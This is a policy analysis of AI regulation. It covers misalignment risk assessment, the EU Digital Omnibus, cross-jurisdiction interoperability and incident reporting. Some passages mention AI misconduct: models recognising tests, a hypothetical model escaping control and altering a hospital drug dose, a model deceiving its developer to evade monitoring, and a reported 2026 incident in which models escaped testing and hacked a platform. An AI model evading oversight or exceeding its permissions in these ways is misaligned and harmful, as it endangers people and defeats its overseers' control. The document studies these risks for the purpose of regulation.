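Measurement is hardest for the most capable models. Anthropic, a leading US developer, assessed its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Most of the claims are judgements of probability. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

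METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This last doubt matters more to a regulator, because a method that produces the same result for safe and dangerous models cannot show whether a developer has complied.

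METR's October *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. This greater access helped less than one might expect. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the redactions covered most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

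The wider field also lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A law that told developers to keep catastrophic risk below a certain level would be very difficult to enforce, and compensation after a catastrophe would be no substitute. For now, governments can more realistically require developers to assess risks, report incidents and give independent evaluators access to the evidence. Several US states have chosen management-based rules of this kind. These rules cannot guarantee a safe result, but they are worth having because they produce the information that an outcome-based rule would need.

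### Reviewing the law: the Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the most prominent example so far of the legal review that paragraph (b) calls for, changed an AI law that was two years old. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, sets out the main changes.

Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, must now meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, with these dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will apply even if the standards are late again.

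The regulation also reduces overlaps with product law. If the rules for medical devices, toys, lifts or watercraft already set similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the AI Act's application in those cases. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer of industrial robots can then work mainly with one set of rules, though the level of protection will depend on what the Commission adopts.

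Some of the changes add or preserve protections. The EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026. Providers who conclude that their system in a listed sensitive area is not high-risk must still register it, but with less information. Legislators also let more developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but rejected the Commission's attempt to lower the legal test from "strict necessity" to ordinary necessity.

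Supporters see these changes as an agile correction. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said they would provide greater legal certainty and more uniform application across the EU. The practical case for delay is strong because, without finished standards, companies would have had to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, and small firms are the least able to absorb the consequences of a wrong guess.

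Critics, including the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, think the omnibus weakens protection. A job applicant ranked by software in early 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the developer will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, records and human oversight. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore lets more recruitment systems stay outside the rules, possibly for years.

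The critics also have a point about predictability. The change became law only days before the original deadline, although negotiators had announced their agreement in May. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that their competitors could now postpone. Lewis Silkin advised clients not to delay because of the new dates, since the duties remain and take a long time to prepare for. But a company that has seen one deadline move may reasonably bet on another extension. The OECD's guidance acknowledges that flexible regulation can involve trade-offs with predictability, legal protection and stability.

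The omnibus fits paragraph (b) better than it fits the OECD's idea of "adapt and learn". Removing duplicate requirements is a sensible result of a legal review and needs no trial period. The high-risk duties, however, had never applied, so legislators had no results to show whether the rules prevented discrimination or discouraged useful products. They learned that the standards and authorities were not ready, which justified a later start but is little evidence of whether the requirements are too strict.

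## Making the rules of different jurisdictions work together

Even good rules create unnecessary work when a company has to comply with several sets of them. For example, a developer of recruitment software may have similar duties under Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act, once the EU law's high-risk rules apply. Recommendation 2.3 asks governments to co-operate so that the work a company does to comply with one law also helps it comply with the other.

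### Interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition

Governments harmonise their rules when they adopt the same ones, as the EU's member states did with the AI Act. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's approval, so the company could sell its recruitment software in Korea on the basis of an EU assessment. Interoperability requires less than either of these. Korean and European authorities would each examine the software under their own law, but the company could give both the same bias tests and records.

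*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. It treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same concept because both simplify the rules, but they differ considerably for governments. Harmonisation requires legislatures to agree on the content of the law, and mutual recognition requires them to trust a foreign authority. Interoperability requires neither, which makes it easier to achieve but limits the savings.

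The OECD took its idea of interoperability partly from data protection. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (Caira, 2023) quotes an earlier OECD description of privacy regimes that work together to help data cross borders "while ensuring the consistent protection of these data". By that standard, countries that make trade easier by abandoning their safeguards have not achieved interoperability.

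### Shared definitions

The easiest step is to share a definition of AI. Since November 2023, the OECD has defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, use almost the same words. A company can therefore draw up one list of its AI systems for both, and regulators can compare their statistics more easily.

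A definition determines which products a law can cover, but not what their makers must do. Laws can also use similar words to define different things. In their laws on the most capable models, California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" in language very close to the OECD's definition of an "AI system". Under the EU AI Act, a model is only a component of an AI system. A lawyer who relied on the similar wording could easily misjudge what each law covers.

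### Crosswalks and common steps

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In 2023 the OECD proposed four common steps for managing AI risks: define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. It could then match existing frameworks to these steps. Caira reported that the main frameworks generally followed the steps and differed mostly on the "govern" step.

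The United States and Singapore made a more detailed comparison. They jointly mapped the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, according to the Policy Network on AI's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft paper by a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum. A Singaporean company can use such a mapping to see which parts of the American framework its tests already address.

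The mapping does not show whether the company's tests are good enough. Two frameworks may both require a bias assessment but accept different amounts of bias. The two mapped frameworks are also voluntary, so even a perfect match between them satisfies no legal duty. The differences the OECD found under "govern" are a more serious obstacle, because that step covers who is responsible and who checks the work, which are often the main concerns of binding law.

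In April 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, supported this approach in an action plan to encourage the adoption of international AI standards and promote dialogue on risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes (G7, 2023). The plan has no deadlines or measurable targets, so it is hard to say whether the G7 has carried it out.

### Common reporting

Later in 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, contains questions about the code's 11 actions, including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. A company publishes one set of answers, which customers and regulators in any country can read and compare with its competitors' answers.

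Participation grew slowly at first. The initial round in 2025 produced 25 reports, and 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). On 28 May the OECD launched a simpler version with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which had pledged to join the first round, were not on the list.

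Pledges are weaker evidence than reports, and companies write the reports themselves. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants on its website but emphasises that this is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A regulator can use a report to decide which questions to ask, but still needs its own evidence of compliance.

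### The due diligence guidance

The OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published in February 2026, applies the OECD's general standards for multinational enterprises to AI. Under the guidance, companies should act on risks as well as describe them. Its six-step process covers the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals for chips to the effects on users, according to the G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*. A multinational can build one process around these steps and add whatever each country's law requires.

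The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD promises interoperability with other frameworks only "where possible", so companies need to know where national law goes further. An online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance was due in mid-2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for multinationals. Caira had announced plans for a similar tool three years earlier, which suggests that such tools take a lot of work to build.

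Civil society groups had wanted stronger guidance. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* criticised the guidance for not identifying many of AI's risks to people and the environment, though OECD Watch still considered it useful. This omission also weakens interoperability, because companies in different countries could follow the same six steps but examine different harms.

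### International standards and mutual recognition

International standards can give companies more precise instructions. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an independent auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. One certificate can reassure customers in many countries. But companies may struggle to choose between standards, as there are many related to AI. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400. Regulators also decide for themselves how much weight to give a certificate, and the AI Act's presumption of compliance covers only officially recognised standards.

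Mutual recognition saves the most work, because a company can avoid a second assessment altogether. It depends on close alignment between institutions, which Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment* (2024) calls "institutional interoperability". Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessment bodies in other countries do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet equivalent requirements. This would help manufacturers whose products need an independent assessment, but not the developer of recruitment software, which does its own assessment.

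### One incident, three reports

Incident reporting still involves a lot of duplication, even when laws share much of their vocabulary. Suppose a US company discovers at 9:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that one of its most capable models has escaped its control, broken into a Belgian hospital's network and changed a drug dose, seriously injuring a patient. The model is also used in New York and was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in both state laws.

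The company must report the incident under California's SB 53 (as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the exact deadlines. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to help demonstrate compliance, and this example assumes that the company has done so.

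| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in this case | Loss of control causing bodily injury | Loss of control causing bodily injury | Cyberattack; serious harm to health |
| Start of the period | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the cyberattack; 15 for the harm to health |
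| Latest date for the first report | 18 March | 6 March, 9:00 | 8 March |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Items in the first report | 4 | The same 4 | 7 |
| Follow-up | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

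If the attack had also caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the European deadline would have been two days and would have fallen on 5 March, before New York's. Both states also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company can meet all of these deadlines by sending everyone a full report by the earliest date, although it will know less by then and will probably have to correct the report later. The rules on which incidents to report are harder to reconcile. If thieves copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to report the theft under the European code. California and New York require a report only if the theft results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm.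 A model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring could be reportable in both states before it harmed anyone, provided it materially increased catastrophic risk, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York's law has the same gap because its definition of a reportable incident has the same four parts as California's.

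A shared form would let the company describe the facts once, and authorities could combine the answers to look for patterns. The European code already covers most of what the states ask for. The form would also need to cover why the incident qualifies under each law and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company would still have to decide which laws applied, meet three deadlines and send the form to three places. The authorities would also need rules on sharing confidential information. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests and can share them with some other government bodies, but neither has to send them to the EU.

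Reporting duties can also overlap within the EU. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report incidents to national authorities. In its draft guidance on that duty, the European Commission (2025) sought to align with the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents "wherever possible", but left incidents involving general-purpose models to other rules. An incident involving a hospital system built on a general-purpose model could therefore lead to two reports, one from the system's provider and another from the model's developer.

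### State laws and federal override in the United States

California and New York are both part of one Adherent, the United States, so the word "within" in Recommendation 2.3 covers the differences between their rules. The US government made the commitment, but the states wrote the reporting laws. New York moved closer to California in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that aligned key definitions but kept the 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own law.

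Both states have also prepared for a federal rule by letting their authorities designate federal reporting requirements that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. A developer that complies with those requirements also satisfies the state duty, though New York would still require a copy of the report. This recognition is one-way and covers only federal rules, so a report to California does not satisfy New York.

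The White House has preferred to remove state rules. A December 2025 executive order sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

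The state laws have survived so far. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could adopt a federal standard. Such a standard could replace several state reports with one. Overriding the state laws without a standard would also end the duplication, but nobody would receive the information.

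### How far the rules diverge

*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), from the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, compares how seven jurisdictions implement the OECD's AI principles. Giardini and Fritz went through eleven rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and categorized each requirement. Across the rulebooks, 74 different requirements appear a total of 744 times (Digital Policy Alert, 2024).

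Agreement on the OECD's principles had evidently not produced similar rules in the seven jurisdictions. Only data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation were required in all seven, and more than a third of the requirements appeared in only one or two. Governments also prioritised the principles differently and drew on ten areas of policy, from consumer protection to content moderation, to put them into practice.

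The total of 744 is a poor measure of overlap because it must include repetitions within a rulebook. If the researchers had counted each requirement at most once per rulebook, the maximum would have been 814, and 744 would have meant that the rulebooks were nearly identical. The finding about the three common requirements is more informative, but it does not measure the burden on companies. Two laws can both require technical documentation but specify different contents, and a requirement that exists in only one country may be cheap to meet and conflict with no other rule.

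The comparison also predates the final versions of Korea's AI Basic Act and the American state laws. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a newer taxonomy for comparing AI regulations across countries and over time, which could help researchers repeat the comparison. A more useful measure for Recommendation 2.3 would be the share of a company's compliance work for one law that it can reuse for another. Governments could estimate this share by asking a few companies to prepare the same product for several markets and record their hours.

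### Objections to interoperability

Critics can argue that making rules compatible pushes them towards the weakest jurisdiction's standards. New York's RAISE Act offers some support for this. The original version allowed fines of up to USD 10 million for a first violation and USD 30 million for later ones. The version closer to California's law reduced the maximum fines to USD 1 million and USD 3 million. Consistency may not have been the only reason, since Governor Hochul was also negotiating under pressure from the White House.

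Compatibility can also raise standards. A company that has to report to New York within 72 hours has little reason to take the 15 days California allows. The states accept federal rules only if those rules meet a minimum standard, and the authorities must withdraw their acceptance if the rules no longer meet it. This is a good safeguard, and governments that negotiate mutual recognition could copy it.

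Another objection is that many countries have little say in choosing the common terms. The Policy Network on AI noted that international discussions of AI governance have left out large parts of the world, mostly in the Global South. Many Latin American countries nevertheless use the EU AI Act, international standards and the NIST framework as benchmarks. This saves them drafting work and helps their exporters, but the borrowed rules may not suit their problems well. The G7's plan encouraged developing countries to adopt the OECD's principles but did not invite those countries to help revise them.

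The deepest disagreement is over whether to have binding rules at all. In autumn 2026 the EU was still adding detail to the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties but kept most of them. The US had no comparable federal law, and its government was trying to remove state ones. The Policy Network on AI suggests that the two approaches can complement each other, with voluntary standards providing early alignment and binding ones ensuring accountability.

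That is plausible for technical work, since a bias test is equally useful whether or not a law requires it. It is less convincing for legal duties. A company that has prepared documents for the AI Act can easily reuse them in a voluntary American framework, but one that has followed only the voluntary framework may lack records that European authorities require. Until the US federal government imposes its own duties, companies that sell in both markets will have good reason to start with the European requirements.
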